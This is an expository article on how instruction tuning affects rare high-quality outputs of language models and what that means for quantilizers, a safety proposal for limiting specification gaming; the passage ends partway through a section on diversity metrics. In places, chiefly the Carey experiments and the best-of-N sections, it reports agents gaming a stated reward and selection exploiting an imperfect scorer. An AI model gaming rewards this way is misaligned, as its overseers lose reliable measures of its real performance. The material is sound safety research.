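# Loss of novel and rare high-quality outputs after instruction tuning

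## What instruction tuning changes and what a quantilizer needs

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over trillions of tokens of web pages, academic papers and code, which produces a pretrained model. They then train it on far less data to answer questions and follow requests like an assistant, which is called instruction tuning. A well-known side effect is that when a tuned model is given the same request many times, its answers resemble one another more than the pretrained model's would. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites earlier reports of this effect in summarization, reasoning and open-ended writing, and measures it across 15 tasks.

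Most users will never notice this effect, but it matters more to anyone who samples a model many times hoping for one unusually good answer. Quantilizers, a proposal from AI safety research, depend on this kind of sampling. A quantilizer picks at random from the best fraction of what a trusted model would produce, whereas an ordinary optimizer searches for the single highest-scoring output. A quantilizer is useful only if the trusted model sometimes produces very good outputs. Instruction tuning makes answers more alike, which could mean that it removes those outputs in particular or that it mostly removes bad and redundant ones.

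### What each training stage does to the distribution

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines a language model as a map from each prompt to a probability distribution over responses. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Any particular long answer is therefore extremely improbable, even a dull one, so it makes more sense to consider the probability of a set of answers, such as all the correct proofs or all the stories an editor would buy. Tuning moves probability from some answers to others but almost never reduces a probability to exactly zero, so a "lost" answer is usually one that has become too rare for anyone to find.

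Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example of the whole sequence because the training data and intermediate models for every stage are public (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The family includes a version that reasons at length before answering (Think) and one that answers directly (Instruct).

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to give those answers a higher probability. In effect, this pulls the model's distribution, including its range, toward that of the examples. Think's SFT used about 2.3 million examples, with answers written by two other AI models.

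Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces examples with judgements. People compare pairs of answers, the developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict which of the two a person would prefer, and then they adjust the language model so that its own samples earn a high reward r(a). Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, worked out what happens if reward is all that counts. The optimal model puts its entire probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on the few that tie for first, and this holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. In practice developers subtract a penalty: a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the tuned distribution has moved from the original one. The optimum then becomes

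p(a) = p₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where p₀ is the distribution before this stage and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Every answer keeps some probability, and a small β means drastic reweighting. Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the fluency and diversity of the original model, though their formula describes an optimum that real training need not reach.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison but no reward model. Given a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring each against the model from before this stage. Because DPO uses only the gap between the two, both probabilities can fall while the gap widens, and the probability they lose then goes to answers that nobody compared. Olmo 3's developers used roughly 200,000 such pairs for Think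 and 260,000 for Instruct. RLHF and DPO are together called preference optimization.

The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), suits tasks where a program can check the answer, such as the final number of a maths problem or code with unit tests. The model makes several attempts, the program marks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. With a pass-or-fail mark, a routine correct solution and an ingenious one get the same reward, so training doesn't reward the model for keeping both. Think's RLVR run used about 105,000 prompts and no KL penalty. Ettinger and colleagues also applied RLVR straight to the pretrained model, in a series named RL-Zero, so that others could study this stage without the effects of the earlier two.

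The first widely read descriptions of the narrowing came from users in 2022. On an online forum, people compared OpenAI's davinci, a pretrained model, with text-davinci-002, a tuned one. When asked whether bugs are real, the tuned model kept giving a stock reply that the question has no one answer. When asked for a random number up to 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its choices fairly evenly. Raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities at sampling time, did little at 1.4 and produced incoherent text at 1.9. The users called this concentration of probability on a few answers mode collapse, a term from image generation, and blamed RLHF. It later emerged that text-davinci-002 had probably never had RLHF. OpenAI's documentation described supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. In one reader's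 quick test, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with reinforcement learning, chose numbers more like davinci did. None of this was a controlled comparison, and davinci was probably not even the direct parent of text-davinci-002, but it was an early hint that supervised training on selected answers can sharply narrow a model by itself.

### The quantilizer and its cost bound

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015 as an alternative to agents that maximize a utility function. Any utility function U that people write down leaves things out, and an agent that searches for the highest U will tend to find actions that score well because of the omissions. *New paper*, the announcement of Taylor's work by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an agent that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

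Besides U, a quantilizer needs a base distribution D over actions, which people have some reason to trust, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It ranks the actions by U, keeps the best ones until their total probability under D reaches q, and samples from that set in proportion to D. For a language model, an action is an answer. At q = 0.1, the quantilizer returns a random draw from the top tenth of what D would produce. At q = 1 it samples from D itself, and as q shrinks toward zero it approaches a maximizer over whatever D can produce.

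Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the property on which the safety argument rests. Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks a. The kept set has total probability q under D, so dividing by q makes its probabilities sum to one, and Q(a) = D(a)/q for each answer inside it. Answers below the cutoff get zero. An answer that straddles the cutoff gets whatever remains, which is no more than D(a)/q. Hence, for every answer,

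Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that an answer does and that U fails to register, and suppose that c(a) is never negative. The expected cost of one sample from the base distribution is C = Σ D(a)c(a). Multiplying both sides of the inequality by c(a) and summing over all answers gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)c(a) = C/q.

Bounding a quantilizer's expected cost doesn't require knowing the cost function c. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of D, and one that draws from the top 1% has at most 100 times. No other strategy with the same bound achieves a higher expected U. If a strategy gave some answer a a probability above D(a)/q, a cost function that put all the harm on that answer would break the bound. The best strategy is therefore a quantilizer, which gives the highest-ranked answers the maximum probability allowed.

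The guarantee depends on the assumption that costs are never negative. Suppose D chooses evenly between two actions, one with a hidden harm of 100 and the other with a hidden benefit of 100. Then C is zero. If U ranks the harmful action first, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks it every time, at an expected cost of 100. Carey's version of the theorem allows hidden benefits up to a ceiling, but the guarantee weakens by (1 − q)/q times that ceiling, which is 99 times the ceiling at q = 0.01. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only plain imitation of D retains any guarantee.

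Carey's experiments give mixed evidence on how well quantilizers work in practice. They used three small control tasks (a car on a hill, a hopping robot and video pinball) in which the stated reward differed from the true score. In all three, agents that maximized the stated reward gamed it and got worse true scores than the quantilizers. The quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only at hopping, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task to which the guarantee applied. The proof assumes exact sampling from Q, but Carey's agents learned an approximation of Q from a limited set of demonstrations.

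### Best-of-N as the practical version

When D is a language model, nobody can list every possible answer to find the cutoff. The usual substitute is best-of-N, which draws N answers, scores each one, and returns the highest-scoring. An answer can be returned only if it is among the N draws, which has probability at most N · D(a), so the expected cost is at most N · C. These bounds have the same form as the quantilizer's, with N in place of 1/q. Best-of-N only approximates the cutoff, because with N = 1/q there is about a 37% chance that none of the draws comes from the top fraction q. An operator who wants a more precise cutoff can draw many more samples, say 100/q, and pick at random among the best 100.

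The cap can also be expressed as a KL divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the bound log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.6 at N = 100. The true figure can be far lower. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example where it never passes log 2, about 0.69, however large N becomes. The formula in that example is the one for a model with two equally likely answers, where the hundredth draw offers nothing that the first few did not. If tuning leaves a model with only a handful of distinct answers, selection is limited in the same way.

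A second problem with large N is that it favours outputs the scorer overrates. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ran best-of-N with an imperfect reward model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. As N grew, accuracy improved at first and then declined, while the modelled reward kept rising. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, also warns of this. Extra draws can therefore reduce quality even when computing power is unlimited.

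### Coverage of rare good outputs

The bound C/q shows why people must be able to trust D. At q = 1/1,000, a harmful answer that D gives once in a million samples may appear once in a thousand. The inequality Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q also means that a quantilizer never produces anything that D would not, so it can only select good outputs that D already produces.

Let G be the set of outputs good enough for the task. The model's coverage, g, is the probability that one sample from it falls in G. Related work uses other measures of coverage. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a "coverage profile", the share of answers drawn from a reference distribution to which the model gives at most 1/N of their reference probability. It proves that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed. Huang and colleagues use the average ratio of an ideal policy's probabilities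 to the model's. If the ideal policy is the model itself restricted to G, that ratio is exactly 1/g.

The number of draws needed to reach a first acceptable answer follows a geometric distribution, as *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes in a similar setting, so finding a member of G takes 1/g draws on average. The quantilizer's fraction q has to shrink as g does. Suppose U ranks everything in G above everything else. If q is larger than g, the kept set contains all of G plus lower-ranked outputs, and the quantilizer picks from G with probability g/q. Every pick lies in G once q falls to g.

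Take a model for which one answer in 1,000 is good enough, and suppose tuning lowers that to one in 20,000.

| | g = 1/1,000 | g = 1/20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average draws to the first member of G | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Draws for a 95% chance of at least one | about 3,000 | about 60,000 |
| Chance of at least one in 1,000 draws | 63% | 5% |
| Chance that a quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 picks from G | 100% | 5% |
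| q at which every pick lies in G | 1/1,000 | 1/20,000 |
| Cost bound at that q | 1,000 × C | 20,000 × C |

The extra draws cost money. The last row is worse, because there the safety guarantee itself has become twenty times weaker. An operator who refuses to accept that and leaves q at 1/1,000 has a quantilizer that misses G nineteen times out of twenty. (Tuning may lower C as well, so a fair comparison of two models looks at C/g for each.)

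Errors in U make matters worse. Suppose the scorer wrongly ranks one answer in 10,000 alongside the members of G. About 91% of the top-ranked material is then good at the higher coverage, but only 33% at the lower coverage, unless tuning has also made the misranked answers rarer. Huang and colleagues have a related general result. With an imperfect reward model, the worst-case shortfall that no selection method can avoid grows with the square root of their coverage ratio. A twentyfold fall in g would multiply that shortfall by about 4.5.

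### Why start from a tuned model

The pretrained model has serious drawbacks as a base distribution, although the importance of g seems to favor it. Pretrained models reproduce what is in their training text, and Korbak and colleagues list offensiveness, social bias, harmfulness and dishonesty among the results. Some alignment researchers doubt that a quantilizer over such a model would be safe, because the human author the model imitates on a given draw may be careless or malicious. A tuned model's outputs are attempts at the task, and developers have trained it to avoid harmful answers, which lowers C if that training works.

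A tuned model's typical answer is also much better. Karouzos and colleagues had an AI judge compare short stories from Olmo 3 before and after tuning, and it preferred the tuned versions' stories more than 97% of the time. On GSM8K, the pretrained model solved 56% of problems per attempt, while the Think model solved 93%. If G means "correct solutions to grade-school problems", tuning raised g substantially.

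The worry is about stricter choices of G. Preference training favours what raters or a reward model reliably like, and supervised training favours what the example-writers usually write. An excellent answer that few people would have written, or that a hurried rater would mark down, may therefore become less likely even as the average answer improves. A user who reads one answer sees the improvement, but a quantilizer with a very small q depends on rare answers that this user rarely sees.

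### Three losses that are easy to confuse

Much of the literature describes a loss of "diversity" or "creativity", terms that cover at least three quantities. Cross-sample diversity is how much answers to the same prompt differ. Per-output novelty is how much a single answer differs from existing text, usually the training data. Coverage is g. A model can have either of the first two without the other. For example, a model that recites a different famous poem each time has high cross-sample diversity but no novelty.

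Coverage can change independently of both. Suppose a model has 100 equally likely answers to a prompt, and only one is excellent. If tuning removes 90 of the mediocre answers, diversity drops steeply but g rises from 1% to 10%. If it instead removes only the excellent answer, g falls to zero while a diversity measure hardly changes.

Real measurements diverge in similar ways. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt from each Olmo 3 model and computed the average distance in meaning between them. Across tasks, it fell from 0.32 in the pretrained model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. On story prompts, Think's distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 while its variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so whether diversity rose or fell depends on the measure. Pass@16 on GSM8K, the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct, was between 94% and 97% for every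 model, tuned or not, so tuning did not destroy the ability to reach ordinary correct answers. But pass@16 is little guide to the rare answers a quantilizer needs, because 16 draws have less than a 2% chance of including a one-in-a-thousand answer.

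## Theory: when training lowers the probability of a rare good output

Reward training makes an answer less likely whenever its reward falls below a threshold that depends on the model's other answers. At least at the optimum, a one-in-a-thousand answer and a common answer with the same reward gain or lose probability by the same factor. Whether this stage suppresses rare good outputs therefore depends mostly on the rewards they receive. The analysis is more complicated for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and reinforcement learning can also lose good answers during training even when the optimum would have kept them.

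### The reweighting and its threshold

In Korbak and colleagues' formula for the optimum of RLHF with a KL penalty, p₀ usually comes from a model that has already had SFT, but the algebra is the same if it is the pretrained model, as assumed here. Let β now stand for the reciprocal of the penalty coefficient, as it does in Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. A large β then means a weak penalty and strong training pressure. For a tuned distribution p, the objective is

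Σ p(a)r(a) − (1/β) · KL(p‖p₀).

Define Z = Σ p₀(a) · exp(βr(a)), the average of exp(βr) over the pretrained model's own answers, and let

p\*(a) = p₀(a) · exp(βr(a)) / Z.

Rewriting p₀ in terms of p\* turns the objective into

(1/β) · log Z − (1/β) · KL(p‖p\*).

The first term does not depend on p. The second is zero when p equals p\* and negative otherwise, so p\* is the optimum. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* suggests the name "reward-tilted reference" for p\*.

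Training to the optimum thus multiplies each answer's probability by exp(βr)/Z. An answer gains only if this factor exceeds one, which means that

r > (1/β) · log Z.

When β is close to zero, the threshold on the right is roughly the mean reward of the pretrained model's answers, so an answer gains probability if its reward is above average. As β grows, the answers with the highest rewards dominate the average in Z, and the threshold rises toward the maximum reward. A good answer then loses probability unless its reward is close to that maximum.

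The same reasoning applies to the set G of outputs good enough for the task. Summing p\* over G gives

new g / old g = (average of exp(βr) inside G) / Z,

where the average weights each member of G by its probability under p₀.

### A worked example

Suppose that a pretrained model gives a routine good answer with probability 0.6 and that this answer has a reward of 1. A rare excellent answer has probability 0.001, and everything else has a reward of 0. The reward model underrates the excellent answer slightly and gives it 0.8. At β = 5,

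Z = 0.6 · e⁵ + 0.001 · e⁴ + 0.399 ≈ 89.5,

and the threshold is log(89.5)/5, or about 0.90. The excellent answer falls short of it and drops to 0.001 · e⁴/89.5, or about 0.0006. The table shows other values of β and what happens if the reward model rates the excellent answer as high as the routine one, or higher.

| | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, if the rare answer has r = 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
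| Routine answer's probability, same case (0.6 before) | 0.80 | 0.995 | 0.99997 |
| Rare answer's probability if r = 0.8 (0.001 before) | 0.0011 | 0.0006 | 0.00003 |
| Rare answer's probability if r = 1.0 | 0.0013 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |
| Rare answer's probability if r = 1.2 | 0.0016 | 0.0045 | 0.083 |

With a reward of 0.8, the rare answer becomes slightly more likely when β is small, and its probability falls below the pretrained level only when β passes about 2.2. Finding it takes 1,000 draws on average in the pretrained model, about 1,600 at β = 5, and 33,000 at β = 20. Over the same range, the chance that a single draw is good rises from 60% to nearly 100%. With a reward of 1.2, the same training makes the rare answer easier to find, and at β = 20 it turns up about once in 12 draws.

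Coverage can also rise while part of G disappears. Suppose two equally rare answers replace the one excellent answer, with the same total probability of 0.001 and rewards of 1.1 and 0.5. Their mean reward is 0.8, below the threshold, yet at β = 5 their total probability rises by 43%. The first answer becomes 2.7 times as likely, while the second loses 86% of its probability. This loss matters little to a quantilizer that needs any one member of G, but it matters a lot if the reward model gives the higher reward to the wrong member.

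*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse because no answer's probability reaches zero. A nonzero probability is of little practical use here, since at β = 20 an operator who takes 1,000 samples has a 97% chance of missing the underrated answer.

### Why a reward model may underrate rare good answers

The example leaves open why an excellent answer would get 0.8 and not 1.2. One candidate explanation is that raters like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They cite psychological research in which people preferred familiar, easily processed material and judged it more truthful. They model the learned reward as

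r(a) = r_true(a) + α · log p₀(a),

plus noise, where r_true is the answer's real merit and α measures how much raters favour what the pretrained model already finds likely. To estimate α they used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and asked whether the answer that a pretrained model found likelier also got the higher helpfulness rating. It tended to. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one pretrained model as the yardstick and 0.65 with another, both far from zero statistically.

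Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

p\*(a) ∝ p₀(a)^γ · exp(β · r_true(a)), with γ = 1 + αβ.

If α is positive, γ exceeds one, and training sharpens the pretrained distribution even among answers of equal merit. With the illustrative values α = 0.1 and β = 5, γ is 1.5. The routine answer in the example starts out 600 times as likely as the rare one. If both have a true reward of 1, the ratio becomes about 14,700 to 1, and the rare answer's probability falls from 0.001 to about 0.00007. Without the bias, it would have risen to 0.0017. To keep the original ratio, the rare answer would need a true reward higher than the routine answer's 1 by α · log 600, or about 0.64.

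This is the most direct argument that preference training disfavours rare good outputs in particular, since under this model a low p₀ is itself a penalty. The evidence supports the direction of the effect more strongly than its size. Zhang and colleagues measured average likelihood per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so their α can't be used directly in the formula. They also matched pairs only on correctness, so the answers could still differ in clarity. Clear writing probably raises both an answer's helpfulness rating and its probability under a pretrained model, so some of the measured bias may be a legitimate reward for clarity.

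Rare answers also differ in how unusual they look. A proof may be rare because one step is hard to think of, while every other line reads like ordinary mathematics. Raters' preference for the familiar should lower such a proof's rating only slightly. It should lower the rating of an experimental short story more, because nearly every sentence in the story is unusual.

A larger dataset would not remove the raters' bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward carries it, because the bias is part of what the reward model is supposed to predict.

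Pooling the judgements of many raters is another possible cause. Dierking and colleagues note that reward training can amplify a slight majority among raters into a strong preference. In the Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model in RLHF, the difference between two answers' rewards is the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 55% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the reward gap is log(55/45), about 0.20. If the two answers began equally likely, A ends up at 73% and B at 27% when β = 5, and A at 98% and B at 2% when β = 20.

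The pooled reward also does not reflect how strongly raters feel. Suppose 30% of raters think an unconventional story is the best they have read all year, and 70% mildly prefer its conventional rival. The pooled reward puts the unconventional story 0.85 below its rival, and at β = 5 training divides its odds relative to the rival by 69. An operator who values stories as the 30% do will find the tuned model a poor source of them. In multiple-choice experiments on cultural values, Dierking and colleagues also found that raising β at a fixed number of training steps made models harder to steer toward the disfavoured view, even when the prompt explicitly asked for it.

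### Why the optimum tends toward a single peak

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, used the same formula to ask whether the objective even has a varied solution. Their answer is that under common settings it does not, however well the optimization works. They compare two answers, a and b, at the optimum:

log [p\*(a)/p\*(b)] = log [p₀(a)/p₀(b)] + β · [r(a) − r(b)].

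If the two started out equally likely, a fixed difference in reward produces an exponential difference in probability. A commonly used penalty coefficient is 0.001, which corresponds to β = 1,000. A reward advantage of 0.1 then makes one answer e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other, a factor above 10⁴³. At that setting the best-rated answer takes practically everything. (The scale of the rewards matters too, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten.)

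If the two rewards are equal, the second term is zero and the original ratio stays the same at any β, so weakening the penalty doesn't change it. Correct answers usually have equal rewards in RLVR, because each one scores 1. A rare correct solution then gains by the same factor as a common one, and its share of all correct solutions stays the same. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity, since they want every high-reward answer to end up with a high probability. For a quantilizer, it is a fairly good outcome. If correct solutions make up 10% of a pretrained model's output and an ingenious one makes up 0.01%, then training that removes all the incorrect answers makes the ingenious one ten times as likely.

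When a rare answer has a higher reward than a common one, β determines which one the model prefers. In one simulation, a common answer had a probability of about 0.017 and a reward of 0.75, while a rarer one had a probability of about 0.0026 and a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the rarer answer overtakes the common one at β ≈ 7.6, and in the simulation the preference switched between β = 6.7 and β = 10. Strong training pressure (a high β) can therefore favour rare outputs, provided the reward scores them higher.

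In a test on a language model, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output a random number that was either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either. Nearly every run with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one of the two numbers, most often 1, which the starting model had favoured. Because the rewards were equal, the formula predicts that training will preserve the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless the starting model almost never produced a 2, training must have narrowed the model's outputs more than the objective called for.

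*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one way this can happen with pass-or-fail rewards. Ideally, training would remove the pretrained model's incorrect answers and preserve the ranking of the correct ones. A real network may be unable to represent that distribution exactly, in which case it can either spread its probability over many correct answers and make some mistakes, or concentrate it on a few correct answers and avoid mistakes. As β grows, mistakes are penalized more heavily relative to lost variety, and training favors the concentrated solution. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction. It fits hard problems with many valid solutions better than it fits the choice between 1 and 2, which any network can represent.

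GX-Chen and colleagues also propose a change to the reward, called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It picks a quality cutoff and takes the likeliest answer above it, z, as an anchor. Every other answer above the cutoff then gets the reward

r(z) + (1/β) · log [p₀(z)/p₀(a)].

Under this reward, p₀(a) · exp(βr) is the same for all of them, so they are equally likely at the optimum. In the worked example at β = 5, with a cutoff of 0.8, the rare answer's reward would rise to 2.28, and the two good answers would each get just under half the probability.

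The gains in the experiments were smaller than this suggests. The 1-or-2 model did learn to produce both numbers in many runs. In a drug-design task that counted distinct molecules above a quality threshold, MARA found 6,834 on average, against 6,569 for the standard method. At a stricter threshold it found 1,796 against 1,614, a difference that was not statistically significant. The method is also affected by the reward model's errors. It does not boost an excellent answer rated below the cutoff, and it boosts a rare bad answer rated above the cutoff as much as a rare good one.

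### Supervised fine-tuning and DPO

The exponential formula doesn't apply to SFT, which has no reward. If the training data contain only one answer to a prompt, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer with probability one, as Dierking and colleagues note. Every other answer loses probability, including better ones. If the data contain many answers, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match their frequencies. At that optimum, an excellent kind of answer that appears once in 1,000 samples from the pretrained model and once in 500 training examples doubles in probability, and a kind that never appears in the training examples falls to zero.

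Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, proved a version of this for a simple model with two bell-shaped clusters, one for an old task and one for a new task. SFT-style training on new data alone drives the old cluster's weight to zero. Training with the KL divergence in the opposite direction, as reward training does, converges to the intended mixture of both. SFT therefore causes more forgetting in this setting, which is consistent with the early anecdotes about text-davinci-002.

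SFT can also broaden a model's outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports cases where the model's answers were more varied than the target data and others where they were less varied. Fine-tuning could move them toward the target in both cases. What SFT does to a rare good output therefore depends on whether the example-writers produced it and on how many training steps the developers run.

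DPO has the same theoretical optimum as RLHF, but in practice it can make even the preferred answer in a pair less likely, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls likelihood displacement. The lost probability sometimes moves to answers with a similar meaning, but it can also move to answers with the opposite meaning, which happened even in training on a single prompt with one-token answers. *DPO-Shift* (2025) tested a model on held-out pairs and found that both preferred and rejected answers were less likely on average after DPO.

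DPO can lower the probability of answers that nobody compared. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single training step on one pair also raised the probability of answers similar in meaning to the preferred one. With many pairs, these side effects interfere with each other, which the paper suggests as a possible cause of displacement. A rare excellent answer appears in few comparisons, if any, so its probability may depend largely on such side effects. If it resembles answers that raters rejected, for instance because both are long or odd, DPO could lower its probability even though nobody judged it. No one appears to have tested this for rare good outputs specifically.

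### Losing the best answer on the way to the optimum

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that the top-rated answer can lose nearly all its probability during training with REINFORCE, the basic algorithm from which most reinforcement learning for language models derives. They called this effect coverage collapse. Yet by the formula, the top-rated answer should never lose probability, because its reward is always at or above the threshold.

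Their demonstration has a single prompt and 102 possible answers. The best has a reward of 1 and starts with a probability of 1/16. A rival has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 1/3. The other hundred have a reward of 0 and share the rest. The model stores a score for each answer, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. If J is the model's current average reward, the first training step changes each score in proportion to

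p(a) · [r(a) − J].

The problem comes from the factor p(a), which scales each answer's update by its current probability. The average reward J starts at about 0.33, so the best answer's score rises by 1/16 × 0.67, or 0.042, times the step size, while the rival's rises by 1/3 × 0.47, or 0.157, times the step size. The best answer is much better, but the rival's score rises more because the rival comes up more often. After the scores are converted back into probabilities that sum to one, the best answer is less likely than before, even though the average reward has gone up.

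This continues as the rival gains probability. When J gets close to 0.8, the push on the best answer is its tiny probability times 0.2, so training stalls on a long plateau. In the demonstration, the average reward first reached 0.99 after 7,364 steps. A developer who stopped at the plateau would have a model with a much higher average reward than before but almost no chance of producing its best answer.

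The run included a KL penalty to the original model, with β ≈ 23.6. The formula's optimum at that setting gives the best answer a probability of more than 95%. The penalty fails to prevent the collapse because losing rare answers barely increases the KL divergence. Removing answers with total probability g and rescaling the rest produces a divergence of only −log(1 − g), which is about 0.065 for this best answer and 0.001 for a one-in-a-thousand answer. Huang and colleagues show that the penalty starts to pull the model back significantly only after coverage has become exponentially worse.

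The general theorem covers any penalty strength and any sufficiently small step size. It constructs cases in which the pretrained model gives the best answer at least one time in six, yet REINFORCE needs a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε to bring the average reward within ε of the maximum and keep it there. Best-of-N on the pretrained model would find the same answer within six draws on average. The proof assumes exact gradients and no interference between answers, so the slowdown is not caused by sampling noise or limited network capacity. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It recommends dividing each reward by the answer's current probability, which removes the advantage that common answers have.

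Huang and colleagues propose a different remedy, which they call reference resets. The developers train for a while with a strong penalty, then make the current model the new reference for the penalty, and repeat. Within each round the model can't move far, so no answer's probability changes by more than a modest factor and the best answer keeps attracting useful updates. If every round reaches its optimum exactly, the result after t rounds is

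p₀(a) · exp(tβr(a)) / Z,

with Z adjusted to match. This is the original formula with t times the β, but the model gets there through a series of small moves. Their theorem allows for approximate rounds as well. If each is accurate enough, then for most prompts the top-rated answers never fall below half of their original total probability. In the demonstration, resetting every 100 steps brought the average reward to 0.99 after 2,911 steps, and resetting every 10 steps did so after 520.

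Some developers, including DeepSeek for its R1 reasoning model, already reset the reference. Others, including the developers of Olmo 3, use no KL penalty in RLVR. The full guarantees for specific algorithms assume a simplified model that adjusts weights on fixed features and treats each answer as a single unit rather than a sequence of tokens.

For a quantilizer, the main limitation of resets is that they protect only the answers with the highest reward. The underrated answer in the worked example has a reward of 0.8, so it gets no protection. About 26 exact rounds at β = 0.78, the strength used in the demonstration, add up to β = 20, which lowers that answer's probability to 0.00003. Because resets fix a failure of optimization, they also make training follow the reward model's mistakes more closely.

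### From direction to size

Theory shows that tuning can suppress rare good outputs, and it predicts the direction of the change if we know how the reward ranks them. Predicting the size of the change for a real model would require numbers that are hard to get. One is the reward for outputs that hardly ever appear in training or in the raters' comparisons. At β = 20, an error of 0.1 in this reward changes the predicted probability about sevenfold. Another is the effective β, which is hard to determine because real training stops long before its optimum and often follows SFT and DPO stages that the formula doesn't describe. The total KL divergence between the models before and after tuning is easier to estimate, but it can be nearly the same whether a one-in-a-thousand answer keeps its probability or loses almost all of it.

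## Benchmarks of released models: counting distinct answers

Most measurements of variety in language models' answers come from benchmarks of released assistants, in which a tester sends a model the same open-ended prompt several times and measures how much the answers differ. In the studies that also included human answers, the models repeated themselves far more than groups of people did. But these benchmarks draw only 8 to 50 answers per prompt, too few to find a one-in-a-thousand answer, and they usually don't test a pretrained model for comparison. They are good evidence that assistants' common answers are alike, but weak evidence about the rare answers that a quantilizer needs.

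### Measuring how much answers differ

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The answers "time is a river" and "time is a thief" each contain three two-word runs. Only four of the six are distinct, because "time is" and "is a" each occur twice, so the variety score is 4/6, or 0.67. If "hours flow like water" replaces the second answer, the score rises to 1, even though both answers now express the same idea. Scores also tend to fall as texts get longer, since common phrases recur. To control for length, *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) cut all the answers to a prompt to the same length. Its measure, based on how surprising each new answer is after the earlier ones, still correlated with both n-gram variety and the embedding measure described next.

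An embedding model turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers), and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, and embedding distance is 1 minus the similarity. Embedding distance handles paraphrase better, but it is affected by a shared topic as well as by a shared idea. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers with a similarity of 0.85 that people rated only 2 out of 5 for overall similarity. Over 90 pairs of answers, embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with people's ratings of similarity in meaning. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation to 0.61.

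A third approach uses an inference classifier, a model that takes two statements and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) compares every pair of replies in both directions and scores +1 for a contradiction, 0 for neither and −1 for an implication. For example, suppose the replies are "I have a dog", "I have a poodle" and "I have never owned a pet". The second reply implies the first (−1), but the first doesn't imply the second (0). The third contradicts both of the others in both directions (+4), so the total is 3. This works for replies that state facts or opinions, but not for short stories, which rarely imply or contradict each other however different their plots are.

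*The Vendi Score* (2022) turns pairwise similarities into an effective number of different answers. For n answers, the similarities form an n × n matrix with ones on the diagonal. Dividing it by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ add up to one, and the score is

Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ · log λᵢ).

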